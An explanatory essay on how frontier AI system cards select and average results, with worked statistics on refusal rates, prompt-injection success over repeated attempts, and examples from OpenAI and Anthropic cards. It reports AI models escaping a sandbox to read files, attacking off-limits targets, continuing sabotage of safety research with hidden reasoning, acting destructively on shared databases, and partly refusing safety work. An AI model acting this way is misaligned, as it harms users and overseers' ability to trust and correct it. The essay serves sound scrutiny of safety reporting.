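# Selective and aggregate reporting in frontier AI system cards

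## What a system card reports and who decides what goes into it

A system card is the document in which an AI developer describes how it tested a new model and why it judged the model acceptable to release. Anthropic and OpenAI use that name, while Google DeepMind splits the material between a "model card" and a safety report. The developer runs most of the tests, decides which results to publish and writes them up. Selective reporting means publishing some results and leaving out others. Aggregate reporting means combining many results into one number, usually an average. No developer can avoid either entirely, because a full record of testing would be unreadable. But both can leave readers more reassured than they should be, even when every published number is correct.

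### From a two-page form to a 300-page report

The system card grew out of a much shorter document, the model card. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018), presented at a conference in January 2019, proposed that anyone releasing a trained model attach a record of one or two pages. Its nine headings ran from the model's version and intended uses to its test data, results and caveats. Face recognition was one of the motivating cases. Commercial systems had failed to detect the face of Joy Buolamwini, then a graduate student at MIT, and she and other researchers went on to show that such systems made disproportionately many errors on groups such as darker-skinned women. These errors came to light only after companies had put the systems into use. Mitchell and colleagues therefore asked developers to report results for each group, and for combinations such as age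 and sex, rather than only in aggregate.

Meta introduced "system cards" in February 2022 to explain how several models work together in one product, according to *AI System Disclosures* (2024), part of a report by the NTIA, a US Commerce Department agency. In March 2023 OpenAI used the name for a document mainly about a model's dangers, which it appended to its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). This card covered convincing falsehoods, illicit advice and "risky emergent behaviors", along with the measures OpenAI had taken against them. OpenAI excluded custom fine-tuning and image inputs from the card's scope, and described its examples as cherry-picked to illustrate particular harms.

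That card ran to 60 pages, according to *GPT-4*, a post on the forum LessWrong. The June 2026 card for Claude Fable 5 has 319 pages, according to the review *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. For Gemini 4 Argon, released in October 2026, Google DeepMind published a 14-page model card and a 217-page safety report. Page counts are a poor guide to candour. Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviews such documents on his blog thezvi, welcomed the long report but found it frustrating because he often could not tell what a score meant.

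### Inside a card from 2026

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) appeared two days apart in September and are fairly typical. (The two Claude names belong to one model: Fable has extra safeguards for general release, while Mythos has looser ones for vetted users.)

Both developers ran refusal tests, sending the model harmful requests and measuring how often it answered safely. They also sent harmless requests to see whether it refused too often. Attack tests add an adversary, who may use a jailbreak or a prompt injection. A jailbreak is a prompt written to get around the model's safety training, and a prompt injection is an instruction hidden in material the model reads while working, such as a web page.

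Alignment tests check for misconduct that no user asked for. In one such test, OpenAI gave its models very hard hacking exercises and planted a second target in the test equipment that a well-behaved model should leave alone. At maximum reasoning effort, the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, mounted a substantial attack on this second target in 55.4% of cases. Astra never did, though OpenAI cautioned that this result does not establish that Astra would respect every boundary in real use.

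Dangerous-capability evaluations test whether a model could help cause severe harm. Anthropic had specialists develop catastrophic biological and chemical scenarios with Mythos 5.1 and rate its help from 0 to 4; the biologists' median rating was 2. The model scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks, and Anthropic treats any score above 0.80 as notable. On a test of designing DNA fragments that evade gene-synthesis screening, it met every criterion for only one pathogen in ten.

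Anthropic ran most of its evaluations in-house but also brought in outside partners, including the independent evaluator METR. One partner saw the model exploit a weakness in its sandbox to read files it should not have been able to access. Anthropic disclosed the incident and rated it low in severity. The card also reports Anthropic's decision on release. Anthropic concluded, "with some uncertainty", that the model does not reach its higher threshold for biological and chemical weapons, and it raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misalignment from very low to low.

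Journalists, legislators and outside researchers work from these documents. The day after Astra's release, The Next Web's *OpenAI's new model aces the benchmarks* (2026) led with the finding that the model is better at hiding. Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025) reports that lawmakers wrote to the company in August 2025 about a "minimal" model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The company replied that it was fulfilling its public commitments. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian institute Simula, compares cards from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. It finds that outsiders cannot reproduce several of Anthropic's strongest benchmark results, which depend on internal test software or very large computing budgets, and that the same is true across the industry. Even expert readers therefore take much of a card on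 trust, and other people mostly read its summary or a news story about the summary.

### Safety frameworks, thresholds and promises

The verdict in a system card depends on a separate document, the developer's own safety framework, which states which capabilities would require stronger safeguards or no release. A threshold is the level of capability or risk at which the framework requires a response. Anthropic's lower weapons threshold, for example, covers a model that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use a known kind of weapon. Its higher threshold covers a model that could substitute for the few specialists able to develop a new kind. A model that crosses a threshold can still be released. OpenAI judged that Astra had reached the "Critical" level for cyberattacks and released it with stronger protections.

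Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. The researchers acknowledge that the criteria are demanding for a young field, but a company that adopted the best practices of all its peers would still reach 51%. The frameworks' wording matters more to a reader of system cards than these totals, because many thresholds depend on terms such as "severe" or "acceptable" with no measurable condition attached, so the developer has to judge whether a model's test score crosses them. Mowshowitz quotes Google DeepMind as concluding that it "cannot rule out" that Argon without safeguards approaches several thresholds.

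Developers' commitments to publish were at first voluntary. In 2023, leading developers promised the White House that they would report publicly on their models' capabilities, limitations and safety tests. Google made similar promises at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, according to Fortune's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro missing model card* (2025). Sixteen companies signed the Seoul commitments, and more joined later. The signatories promised public transparency except where disclosure would increase risk or reveal disproportionately sensitive commercial information, according to the text quoted in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* (2025). These promises left developers free to choose the tests and how to present them. The European Union and California have since introduced legal duties.

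### The choices behind a reported result

A developer has to choose which version of the model to test. Training produces many checkpoints, which are versions saved at particular points, and waiting to test the last one delays the release. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) gives results for a "near-final" checkpoint throughout. Anthropic mostly tested the final Mythos 5.1, but for some biology tests it used an earlier version without safeguards, because refusals would have hidden what the model knew. That choice makes the model look more dangerous, so testing a version other than the released one does not always make a model look better.

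The next choice is which tests to include. OpenAI dropped two older prompt-injection tests from the Astra card because recent models had saturated them, scoring too close to the maximum for the tests to distinguish one model from another. This is sensible, though it also ends a series that readers could have followed from card to card. Results also depend on elicitation, which is the use of prompts, tools, extra training and repeated attempts to draw out a model's full ability. A model with web search and many tries will usually outscore the same model answering once from memory. In a dangerous-capability evaluation, weak elicitation therefore produces a low score that can be mistaken for evidence of safety.

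The choice of metric can change how models rank on the same set of answers. OpenAI tested Astra on HealthBench, a set of health conversations, and adjusted the scores for length because long answers tend to earn more points. Astra ranked first of five OpenAI models on the adjusted scale, with 58.3. On the raw scale it scored 56.9 and ranked third, behind GPT-5.6 Terra (58.7) and the older GPT-5.5 (58.4). OpenAI published both sets of scores and explained the adjustment, so readers can judge for themselves. A card with only one set would have been just as accurate, but it wouldn't have shown readers that the ranking depends on the adjustment.

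A developer who picks a pass mark after seeing the scores can also fit it to the result. *MERCI Cards* (2026) describes a system for writing up statistical results. The system averaged 0.92 across its quality measures but would have failed a minimum of 0.80 on two of them. The researchers had set no minimum in advance, and they count that as a lesson.

A score also needs a baseline, the model or person the developer compares it with. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) states that it compares each model with its predecessor. Mowshowitz accuses Google of switching between two older Gemini models as the baseline so that Argon always won.

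Finally, someone condenses two hundred pages into a few sentences. Anthropic's summary describes Mythos 5.1 as slightly worse than Claude Opus 5 on overall misaligned behaviour, but better than Mythos 5 and Claude Sonnet 5. The summary would still have been true if the writer had included only the two favourable comparisons.

### How honest choices add up

Take an invented developer about to replace Model A with Model B. The team tests a checkpoint from three weeks before release, because the tests take three weeks. It writes 200 harmful requests in each of five categories and sends each one once, to save money. It had planned a test of long conversations too, but the automatic grader kept making mistakes, so the team dropped it. The unsafe answers come out like this:

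| Category (200 requests each) | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 12 | 1 |
| Hate speech | 9 | 3 |
| Illegal drugs | 14 | 2 |
| Self-harm | 9 | 2 |
| Weapons | 6 | 22 |
| All 1,000 requests | 50 (5%) | 30 (3%) |

The team prints only the bottom row to keep the card short. It compares Model B only with Model A because rival companies use different requests. The summary reads, "In our refusal tests, Model B gave 40% fewer unsafe answers than its predecessor."

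The arithmetic is right, but the rate of unsafe answers on weapons, where a single answer could do the most harm, rose from 3% to 11%. If each attempt has an independent 11% chance of producing an unsafe answer, someone who tries ten times has about a 69% chance of getting at least one (1 − 0.89¹⁰). The last three weeks of training may have changed the rate again, and nobody knows what happens in long conversations. Every decision had a respectable reason, and a colleague reviewing any one of them might well have approved it.

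### False, misleading and incomplete

Complaints about system cards often lump together faults that should be treated separately. Some statements are false. For example, OpenAI published wrong HealthBench figures for Astra and replaced them nineteen days later, noting in the change log that it had misconfigured the evaluation. Nothing in the card suggests that anyone meant to deceive.

A true statement can mislead an ordinary reader into a false belief, as the 40% in the invented card does for anyone worried about weapons. Simula's researchers say the Fable 5 and Mythos 5 card misleads in this way. Anthropic disclosed that some safety results had worsened, but the researchers found the headline above that disclosure too reassuring.

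When a system card leaves out information, it matters whether the developer says so. OpenAI openly declined to give GPT-4's size or the details of its training data, so readers knew what was missing. But if a developer runs a test and never mentions it, readers have no reason to ask about it.

It is often easier to establish what is wrong with a system card than why. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) accepts that developers have an incentive to present their systems favourably and may disclose selectively. That incentive justifies scrutiny, but it does not establish the reason for any particular omission. NTIA found that uneven documentation makes it hard to "distinguish obfuscation from unknowns". Cards also contain unfavourable results that a developer concerned only with looking good would have cut. For example, OpenAI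 reported that one GPT-5 model did significantly worse than its predecessor on threatening hate speech and on sexually exploitative content.

Evidence of a developer's intent has to come mostly from outside the card, for instance from test plans written before the results or from a log of every run. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposed reporting format, includes some of the questions that would help: whether evaluators tested earlier versions without reporting those tests, whether the results belong to the released model, and who received the results at each stage before publication. Without those answers, a reader can often show that an average makes a model look better than it is, but can seldom show that the developer chose the average for that reason.

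## Averages that hide failures in particular categories

The invented card in the previous section had 200 requests in every category, so its overall rate was a plain average of five category rates. Real test sets are often less even. A developer usually pools all the prompts, counts the safe answers and divides by the total, which gives a weighted average:

S = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₖsₖ, where wᵢ = nᵢ ÷ N

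The overall safe rate is the average of the safe rates in each category, weighted by the number of prompts in each. A category with many prompts therefore gets a large weight, even if a bad answer in it could do little harm.

Suppose a test contains 1,900 requests for help with petty scams and 100 for help with making a nerve agent. The old model gives unsafe answers to 57 of the scam requests and 2 of the nerve-agent requests. The new model gives unsafe answers to 19 scam requests and 20 nerve-agent requests. The overall safe rate has risen from about 97% to 98%, while failures on nerve agents have risen tenfold. Because scams make up 95% of the test, a one-point improvement on scams cancels a 19-point deterioration on nerve agents. Failing every nerve-agent request would lower the overall safe rate by at most five points.

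If the developer had averaged the two category rates with equal weight, the safe rate would have dropped from 97.5% to 89.5%. The choice of weights can also change which model ranks first. *What Does an Evaluation License?* (2026) uses two weightings to recompute scores from the same answers on BFCL, a test of whether models use software tools correctly. When every question counts equally, Claude Haiku 4.5 scores 81.1% and GPT-4.1-mini scores 79.7%. When each of ten groups of questions counts equally, GPT-4.1-mini leads by 77.6% to 76.9%. The calculation is exploratory, since it covers 3,399 of the test's 3,981 questions, and both gaps are small.

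### Tests that nearly every model passes

An average is even less informative when the test is saturated. On 400 prompts, a model that fails 1% of the time will produce about four unsafe answers, and one that fails half as often will produce about two, a difference small enough for chance to reverse. Even a perfect score is inconclusive, because a model with a true failure rate of 1% has about a 5% chance of completing 300 prompts without a failure.

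OpenAI acknowledged the problem in the GPT-5 card of August 2025. It wrote that its standard test of requests for disallowed content "no longer provides a useful signal" of incremental changes in safety, and that it planned to stop publishing the results. It had built a harder set of multi-turn conversations, representative of real use, to replace the test. OpenAI reported results on this set in its later card for GPT-5.4 Thinking and described the set as deliberately difficult.

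OpenAI's system card for its reasoning model o1 (2024) shows how much a saturated test can miss. On the standard refusal test, the older GPT-4o and the small reasoning model o1-mini both had a safe rate of 0.99. On a harder test that OpenAI created to measure further progress, GPT-4o scored 0.713 and o1-mini 0.932, which means GPT-4o failed about four times as often.

Models will normally fail a harder test much more often than they fail in everyday use, because the test's writers pick difficult cases. Readers can't convert one failure rate into the other. The test is still useful for comparing models and finding weak categories, and the o1 results are most informative when used in these ways.

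### The refusal tables in the o1 card

The full o1 model succeeded an early version called o1-preview. On the harder refusal test, the overall safe rate slipped from 0.934 for o1-preview to 0.92 for o1. Converting OpenAI's safe rates into failure rates gives this breakdown:

| Category | GPT-4o | o1-preview | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threatening harassment | 15.5% | 10.0% | 7.2% |
| Sexual content involving minors | 29.3% | 6.9% | 12.1% |
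| Sexually exploitative content | 51.7% | 5.1% | 5.1% |
| Violent illicit requests | 22.2% | 3.7% | 3.7% |
| Non-violent illicit requests | 31.2% | 3.9% | 13.4% |
| Overall | 28.7% | 6.6% | 8.0% |

The overall failure rate was 1.4 percentage points higher for o1 than for o1-preview. Failures on non-violent illicit requests more than tripled, and failures on sexual content involving minors rose by about three quarters. Two categories did not change, and o1 did better on threatening harassment, which partly offset the increases.

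OpenAI published all of this. The overall scores are on page 3 of the card and the category scores are in an appendix on page 42, with a pointer from one to the other. On page 3, OpenAI writes that the o1 models match or outperform GPT-4o and improve on it substantially on the harder test. Both statements are true, and o1 beats GPT-4o in all five categories. (A later section discusses the choice of GPT-4o as the baseline.) But a reader who stopped at page 3 would have seen a fall from 0.934 to 0.92 and had no reason to suspect that one kind of failure had tripled.

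The main text showed the decline on prompts that combined text and images, where OpenAI reported a safe rate of 0.96 for o1 and 0.99 for GPT-4o. The appendix shows a decline in each of the three categories tested, which included exploitative sexual content and self-harm. OpenAI's commentary mentioned only that o1 had become far better at answering harmless requests. It complied with 96% of them, up from 48% for GPT-4o. That is a large gain for users, and some people would accept a few more unsafe answers for the sake of it, but they would need to know about the decline to make that choice.

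### Could the increases be noise?

A model that answers the same kind of request many times will fail slightly more often on some occasions than on others. The standard error measures the typical size of this chance variation. For a failure rate p measured on n prompts, it is

SE = √(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

The standard error of the difference between two models' scores is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors. By convention, researchers call a difference statistically significant when it is at least about twice its standard error.

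OpenAI did not say how many prompts the harder test had in each category, so readers cannot directly calculate whether the increases are statistically significant. The increase on non-violent illicit requests would be significant if that category had more than about 65 prompts. The increase on sexual content involving minors would need about 245.

Readers can estimate the minimum number of prompts in a category from the decimals in its published scores. OpenAI published safe rates of 0.707, 0.931, 0.879 and 0.948 for four models on the minors category. If each model answered each prompt once, the smallest set that could produce all four figures has 58 prompts. The same reasoning gives 231 for non-violent illicit requests. These sizes are inferences, and larger sets could also fit.

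If the figures are taken at face value, o1-preview gave 4 unsafe answers on minors and o1 gave 7. The difference of 5.2 points has a standard error of 5.4, so chance could easily explain it. On non-violent illicit requests, the count rose from 9 to 31, a difference of 9.5 points with a standard error of 2.6. Chance is a very poor explanation for that increase, even allowing for this being the worst of five categories.

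Another OpenAI test supports the same reading. It used WildChat, a public collection of real ChatGPT conversations, and took the 200 conversations in each category that OpenAI's moderation tool scored highest. In the category for minors, o1-preview gave 5 unsafe answers and o1 gave 6. WildChat has no category for non-violent illicit requests, but the standard refusal test does, and both models scored 1.00 on that test.

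So the alarming figure on minors may be noise, while the one on illicit requests probably reflects a real change in the model. Without the number of prompts, a reader of the card could not tell these cases apart and might reasonably have worried more about the wrong one. The formula also shows that small categories produce erratic rates, which partly justifies OpenAI's decision to lead with the overall figure, but printing the number of prompts beside each rate would have addressed that problem.

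OpenAI handled this better in the GPT-5 card by stating which declines it considered real. Gpt-5-main, the fast model in the GPT-5 family, did worse than GPT-4o in several categories of the new, harder test. OpenAI attributed the declines on sexual content involving minors, threatening harassment and non-violent hate to noise, and identified two others as statistically significant. Its researchers read the unsafe answers in one of those two categories, sexually exploitative content, and judged them low in severity, though outsiders have to trust that judgement.

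### A single score for misalignment

Refusal tests count only unsafe answers. Developers also publish composite scores that combine very different kinds of misconduct. The most prominent example in the June 2026 card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 is Anthropic's "misaligned behavior" score.

Anthropic starts with about 1,450 scenario descriptions, most of them written by hand. They include attempts at misuse, opportunities for the model to misbehave on its own initiative, and ordinary work. Two AI models act as investigators, and each explores every scenario with the model under test, for a total of about 2,900 investigations. An investigator can play the user, invent the results of software tools, and rewind the conversation to try again. A third model then reads each transcript and rates it from 1 to 10 on several dozen dimensions. One of these, misaligned behaviour, covers both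 cooperation with human misuse and bad actions the model takes unprompted. The published score is the mean of this rating over all the investigations.

The process therefore aggregates twice, first when the judge rates fraud, sabotage and reckless deletion of files on one scale, and again when the mean combines serious scenarios with routine ones. For example, 86 of the scenarios, about 6% of the total, continue real work sessions that offered good opportunities to subvert Anthropic and its safety work. If a new model scored two points worse in every one of them and the same everywhere else, its overall score would rise by only 0.12.

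Anthropic cautions that the absolute scores depend on the mix of scenarios and are useful mainly for comparing models. Using the same scenarios for each model removes that problem, but the comparison still shows only the net change, so a model that has become more honest but more destructive can score the same as its predecessor.

The card's executive summary describes Mythos 5 as "roughly comparable" to Claude Opus 4.8 in its behaviour, slightly behind Mythos Preview, the restricted model it replaced, and ahead of all other earlier Claude models. The shorter announcement on Anthropic's website called the level of misaligned behaviour low and similar to that of Opus 4.8, showed one chart of the composite score and referred readers to the card for the rest. Its paragraph on alignment didn't mention any result that had got worse.

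### What the card reports underneath

Several results did get worse, and Anthropic reports them in the body of the card. These are some of them, with two that improved or stayed between the older models:

| Test | Mythos 5 | Mythos Preview | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appropriate handling of long conversations about suicide and self-harm, with no system prompt (higher is better) | 54% | 70% | 61% |
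| Successful prompt injections while browsing, with the safeguards then in use (lower is better) | 6.5% | 2.0% | 0.5% |
| Continuing to sabotage safety research when the transcript already contains sabotage (lower is better) | 14% | 2% | 1% |
| Partly refusing to help with safety research (lower is better) | 7.2% | 14.6% | 15.5% |
| Successful prompt injections while operating a computer, without extra safeguards (lower is better) | 0.82% | 0.43% | 7.14% |

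The self-harm results also differ between a saturated test and a harder one. On single messages, Mythos 5 responded safely 99.67% of the time, marginally ahead of Mythos Preview. In long conversations it was 16 points behind. The margins of error are 13 and 14 points, so chance could account for that gap, but Anthropic's experts also read the conversations and found the model slightly weaker. It more often suggested substitutes for self-harm, such as drawing on the skin in red marker, which is clinically contested advice. Anthropic reduced these problems with a system prompt, a set of instructions the model receives before every conversation. With that prompt, Fable 5 handled 96% of the conversations appropriately, compared with 85% for Opus 4.8. Developers who build on the model without a similar prompt get the weaker behaviour.

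Anthropic responded to the browsing result with new safeguards that stopped every attack in the test, and said it planned to deploy them. The executive summary describes Mythos 5's resistance to attack as broadly comparable to that of its two predecessors. It cites the coding and computer-use tests, where Mythos 5 came between them, and adds that the model achieved the best result yet on an outside benchmark. These statements are accurate, but the summary omits the browsing test, on which Mythos 5, with the safeguards then in use, did worse than both predecessors.

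Anthropic also took transcripts of real coding sessions in which Claude models had acted destructively, cut them off just before the damage, and let different models continue. Mythos 5 acted destructively more often than Opus 4.8, and its destructive actions tended to affect more, such as a shared database instead of local files. Anthropic flagged only 1–2% of sessions, even though it had picked the transcripts to provoke this behaviour. The executive summary mentions that Mythos 5 sometimes acts recklessly, and a longer list of findings at the start of the alignment chapter gives the comparison with Opus 4.8.

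### "Seven times more likely"

The sabotage result has attracted the most attention. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, ran the sabotage experiment on a pre-release version of Mythos 5. In an article on the card, Simula's Centre for AI Security and Safety (CAISS) wrote that Mythos 5 is about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research.

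The ratio is correct for the comparison with Mythos Preview. In the institute's results, Mythos 5 actively continued to compromise research 14% of the time, compared with 2% for Mythos Preview. Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 did so 1% of the time each, which makes the increase over them fourteenfold. But CAISS's article omits the absolute rates. It also omits the test conditions, which change what the figure means. The testers used prefilling, which means they wrote the earlier part of the transcript themselves, including acts of sabotage attributed to the model, and then measured whether the model continued the sabotage. When they gave Mythos 5 ordinary research work with no sabotage in the transcript, it never compromised the research.

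The institute found no evidence that Mythos 5 sabotages safety research of its own accord, although a reader of CAISS's sentence could easily conclude that it does, and that it does so seven times as often as before. The institute still called the increase noteworthy. A model might slide into misconduct by small steps, or begin a harmful task because it misunderstood the user, and a tendency to continue would make either case worse. One misaligned copy of a model might also spread its behaviour by feeding such transcripts to others. In 69% of the cases where Mythos 5 continued the sabotage and the planted transcript included reasoning, the model's reasoning did not match its visible output, which the institute treats as a sign of covert behaviour. The rate was almost identical for Mythos Preview and zero for Opus 4.8.

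Anthropic's own audit found a similar weakness. Mythos 5 behaved worse than both Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8 when investigators planted harmful turns in a conversation, but the composite score barely reflects this. Anthropic listed the finding at the start of the alignment chapter, where it also mentioned the institute's tests and said it did not consider the behaviour fully novel or actively dangerous.

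CAISS's article also condenses several results into one overly general statement, that the model and its safeguards are less effective against prompt injection. This is true of the browsing test, and of coding and computer use when Mythos 5 is compared with Mythos Preview. But Mythos 5 resisted attacks in coding and computer use far better than Opus 4.8 did.

### Does publishing the details answer the criticism?

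Simula's researchers see the contrast between the card's reassuring headline and the regressions disclosed below it as the clearest sign that Anthropic presents the model more favourably than the evidence supports. They found similar regressions in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5 and do not consider the problem unique to Anthropic.

Much in the card supports a defence. Anthropic printed the UK institute's conclusions at length, including the unfavourable ones, with the rates and the test conditions. In an unusual check on its own candour, it also gave an instance of Mythos Preview a near-final draft of the alignment chapter and access to many internal discussions, and asked whether the draft left out or misrepresented anything important. According to the resulting review, the chapter was fair and included every substantive concern from those discussions. The review also noted that Anthropic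 had expected some of the regressions as side effects of other decisions, which the chapter does not explain. Anthropic thought the tone of the review slightly too warm. A developer's own model is not an independent auditor, but few outsiders could have compared the draft with the internal record.

Anthropic did not conceal these results, but it can be criticized for how little it emphasized them, especially in its shortest texts. The alignment chapter reports the sabotage result within its first few pages. The executive summary mentions self-harm and reckless actions, but not the sabotage or browsing results. The alignment paragraph of the launch announcement gives only a single composite score and the word "low". Far more people read announcements than read page 130 of a system card, and Anthropic could have named the two or three largest regressions in one sentence of the announcement.

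### When an average is the right number

Pooling many prompts reduces noise, so an average can show changes that a breakdown can miss. Anthropic's test of single harmful requests covers 16 policy areas in seven languages. Its overall rates have margins of error of about 0.2 points, which is precise enough to establish that Mythos 5, at 97.09%, improved on Mythos Preview, at 95.86%. The margins on the long self-harm conversations were about 60 times as wide. An average might reveal a general decline that is too small to detect in any single category.

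An overall score also protects developers from selective critics. OpenAI's standard refusal test has twelve categories. If a new model were as safe as the old one in every category, and each comparison independently had a 5% chance of a false alarm, there would be a 46% chance (1 − 0.95¹²) of at least one apparently significant change. A critic who looked only for bad results could therefore often find some. A breakdown by category is fair evidence against a model only if it includes sample sizes and corrects for the number of comparisons.

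For some purposes, the overall failure rate is what matters. A company that wants to estimate how many unsafe answers its chatbot will produce next month needs an average weighted by what its users actually ask. The estimate will be sound if the test prompts resemble those requests and if one unsafe answer is about as bad as another. Treating unsafe answers as equally bad may be close enough for spam and mild insults, but it is a poor assumption for any category in which a single unsafe answer could help someone kill many people. For each of those categories, the company would want a separate failure rate.

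## Failure rates per attempt and failures at large scale

Even a separate failure rate for each category leaves out how many times people will try. In the invented card, an 11% failure rate on weapons requests became a 69% chance of at least one unsafe answer over ten attempts. In general, if each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

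P(k) = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If each attempt independently has a p = 0.1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 9.5% over 100 attempts and 63% over 1,000. The attempts can also come from different people. If a million people each make one attempt, about 1,000 of them will succeed.

Prompt injection scales in the same way. In its November 2025 card for Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic pointed out that one malicious instruction on a public web page could compromise any AI agent that reads the page. The attacker gets a fresh attempt with every visit and does not have to pick a victim. An attack success rate, which is the share of attacks that make a model do something its rules forbid, is therefore hard to interpret unless the developer also states the number of attempts. (Developers measure capabilities over repeated attempts too, using pass@k, which a later section covers.)

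### What a result of zero rules out

Zero failures in n independent tests rules out, at the usual 95% confidence, only failure rates above about 3/n, as in the earlier example of a perfect score on 300 prompts. A model with failure rate p passes all n tests with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which drops to 5% when p is about 3/n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. To rule out a rate above one in a million, a developer would need about three million tests without a failure.

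Treating repeated attempts as independent can overstate the sample size. In its July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic tested the model's resistance to prompt injection in 129 simulated browsing environments, with ten attempts in each. No attack succeeded with the strongest safeguards switched on. If all 1,290 attempts were independent, the rule of three would put the true success rate below about 0.23% with 95% confidence. But the ten attempts in each environment share most of their circumstances, so 129 is the safer sample size. The result then allows for successful attacks in up to about 2.3% of such environments.

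The rule also assumes that future attacks will resemble the ones in the test. In one test in Anthropic's card for Opus 4.5, the model operated a computer through its graphical interface while an automated attacker made 200 attempts per scenario. No attack succeeded when the model used extended thinking, which lets it reason before it acts. Anthropic called the test saturated and obtained a stronger attacker from Gray Swan, the security firm that had supplied the first one. Three months later, in the February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic reported results for Opus 4.5 against the new attacker in the same configuration. A single attempt succeeded 28.0% of the time, and at least one of 200 attempts succeeded in 78.6% of the scenarios.

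### Claude Opus 4.5 at one, ten and a hundred attempts

The Opus 4.5 card also reported results from Gray Swan's Agent Red Teaming (ART) benchmark. Thousands of skilled attackers had competed to break a range of AI models, and Gray Swan kept the attacks that worked on several models. It then measured how often an attacker would succeed within one, ten and a hundred attempts. Anthropic published the results as a chart. The figures for Opus 4.5 come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, and those for two rival models come from Simon Willison's transcription. The columns marked "if independent" apply the formula above to the one-attempt rate.

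| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 10, if independent | 100 attempts | 100, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 33.6% | 38% | 63.0% | 99% |
| GPT-5.1 | 12.6% | 58.2% | 74% | 87.8% | over 99.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 12.5% | 60.7% | 74% | 92.0% | over 99.9% |

The 4.7% figure alone badly understates a persistent attacker's chance of success. Applying the formula to it overstates that chance, since all of the attacker's first hundred attempts fail in 37% of cases.

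The most likely explanation is that 4.7% is an average over cases with very different success rates. If attacks never worked in 37% of scenarios and worked 7.5% of the time in the other 63%, applying the formula to each group separately would give overall success rates of 4.7% for one attempt, 34% for ten and 63% for a hundred, which is almost exactly what Gray Swan measured. Other divisions would fit too, because three numbers are not enough to determine the distribution, and some of the variation may be between attacks rather than between scenarios. But whenever success rates vary between cases and the attacker does not learn from one attempt to the next, applying the formula to the average rate always overestimates the success rate for repeated attempts.

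The one-attempt figure is the same whether the model's weakness is spread thinly across all tasks or confined to some kinds of task. The difference matters a great deal to a company deciding whether to use the model. A thinly spread weakness exposes every customer to a small risk, while a confined one leaves some customers nearly safe and means others should expect a determined attacker to get through.

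The 63% for Opus 4.5 is probably a combined figure for direct and indirect attacks. Anthropic published two ART charts for that model. One covered only indirect attacks, which are hidden in material the model reads, and the other added direct attacks and jailbreaks by the user. In the Opus 4.6 card, Anthropic dropped the direct attacks, corrected some grading errors with Gray Swan's help and gave Opus 4.5 an attack success rate of 16.5% at a hundred attempts. On the same basis, the rate for Opus 4.6 was 14.8% without extended thinking and 21.7% with it. Comparing the old 63% with the new 14.8% would therefore suggest a large improvement between the two models, although the like-for-like change was less than two points.

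Anthropic made the change to focus on third parties who hijack a user's task, rather than on direct attacks, which come from the user. The technology news site VentureBeat considers this reasoning sound but points out that the change makes year-to-year comparisons harder.

### One model in two settings

The Opus 4.6 card shows how much attack success can depend on the model's task. In coding tasks, Gray Swan's automated attacker, which refines its attacks as it goes, never succeeded in 200 attempts per goal, even without added safeguards. In tasks using a graphical interface, with extended thinking and no added safeguards, it succeeded on 17.8% of single attempts and in 78.6% of scenarios within 200 attempts. Safeguards reduced these rates to 9.7% and 57.1%.

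Anthropic's later cards describe a computer-use test with 14 scenarios, and 78.6% is 11 out of 14. If every scenario had a 17.8% chance of being broken on each attempt, all 14 would almost certainly have been broken long before the 200th attempt, so the three that were not must have been much harder to break. If the coding test had 40 scenarios, as Anthropic's later ones did, its score of zero is consistent with a true rate as high as about 7%.

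Anthropic argues that the computer-use figures overstate the danger in practice because the attacker had been optimised against Claude, the model always encountered the planted instruction, and the scenarios were simpler than real work. The Opus 5 card adds that real attackers rarely know the exact deployment they are attacking and that repeated attempts make detection more likely. These are good reasons not to treat 78.6% as a forecast for an ordinary customer, but they are weaker when an attacker plants one instruction where thousands of agents will read it, because no single victim sees repeated attempts.

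### What Anthropic, OpenAI and Google disclosed

VentureBeat compared what three developers published about prompt injection in early 2026. Anthropic broke down attack success rates for Opus 4.6 by setting, by number of attempts, and with and without safeguards. OpenAI gave GPT-5.2's scores on two benchmarks without any of those breakdowns. Google called Gemini 3 "our most secure model yet" and reported improvements over earlier models but no absolute rates. Without breakdowns, readers can miss large differences in failure rates. When Promptfoo, a company that tests AI systems, attacked GPT-5.2, jailbreaks succeeded 4.3% of the time at baseline and 78.5% of the time in multi-turn conversations.

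Little had changed by the time of a second comparison, in which VentureBeat looked at Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the later Gemini 3 models. OpenAI reported a single score from one injection test, which used known attacks on the connectors that link ChatGPT to other services. Google had published no injection benchmark.

OpenAI's score fell from 0.998 to 0.963 with GPT-5.5. On a scale where 1 is perfect, that looks like a drop of about 3.5%, but the failure rate rose from 0.2% to 3.7%, roughly eighteenfold. Over ten independent attempts, the chance of at least one failure would rise from 2% to 31%. Few readers who see a table of scores between 0.95 and 1.00 will think to subtract each score from 1 and compare the results.

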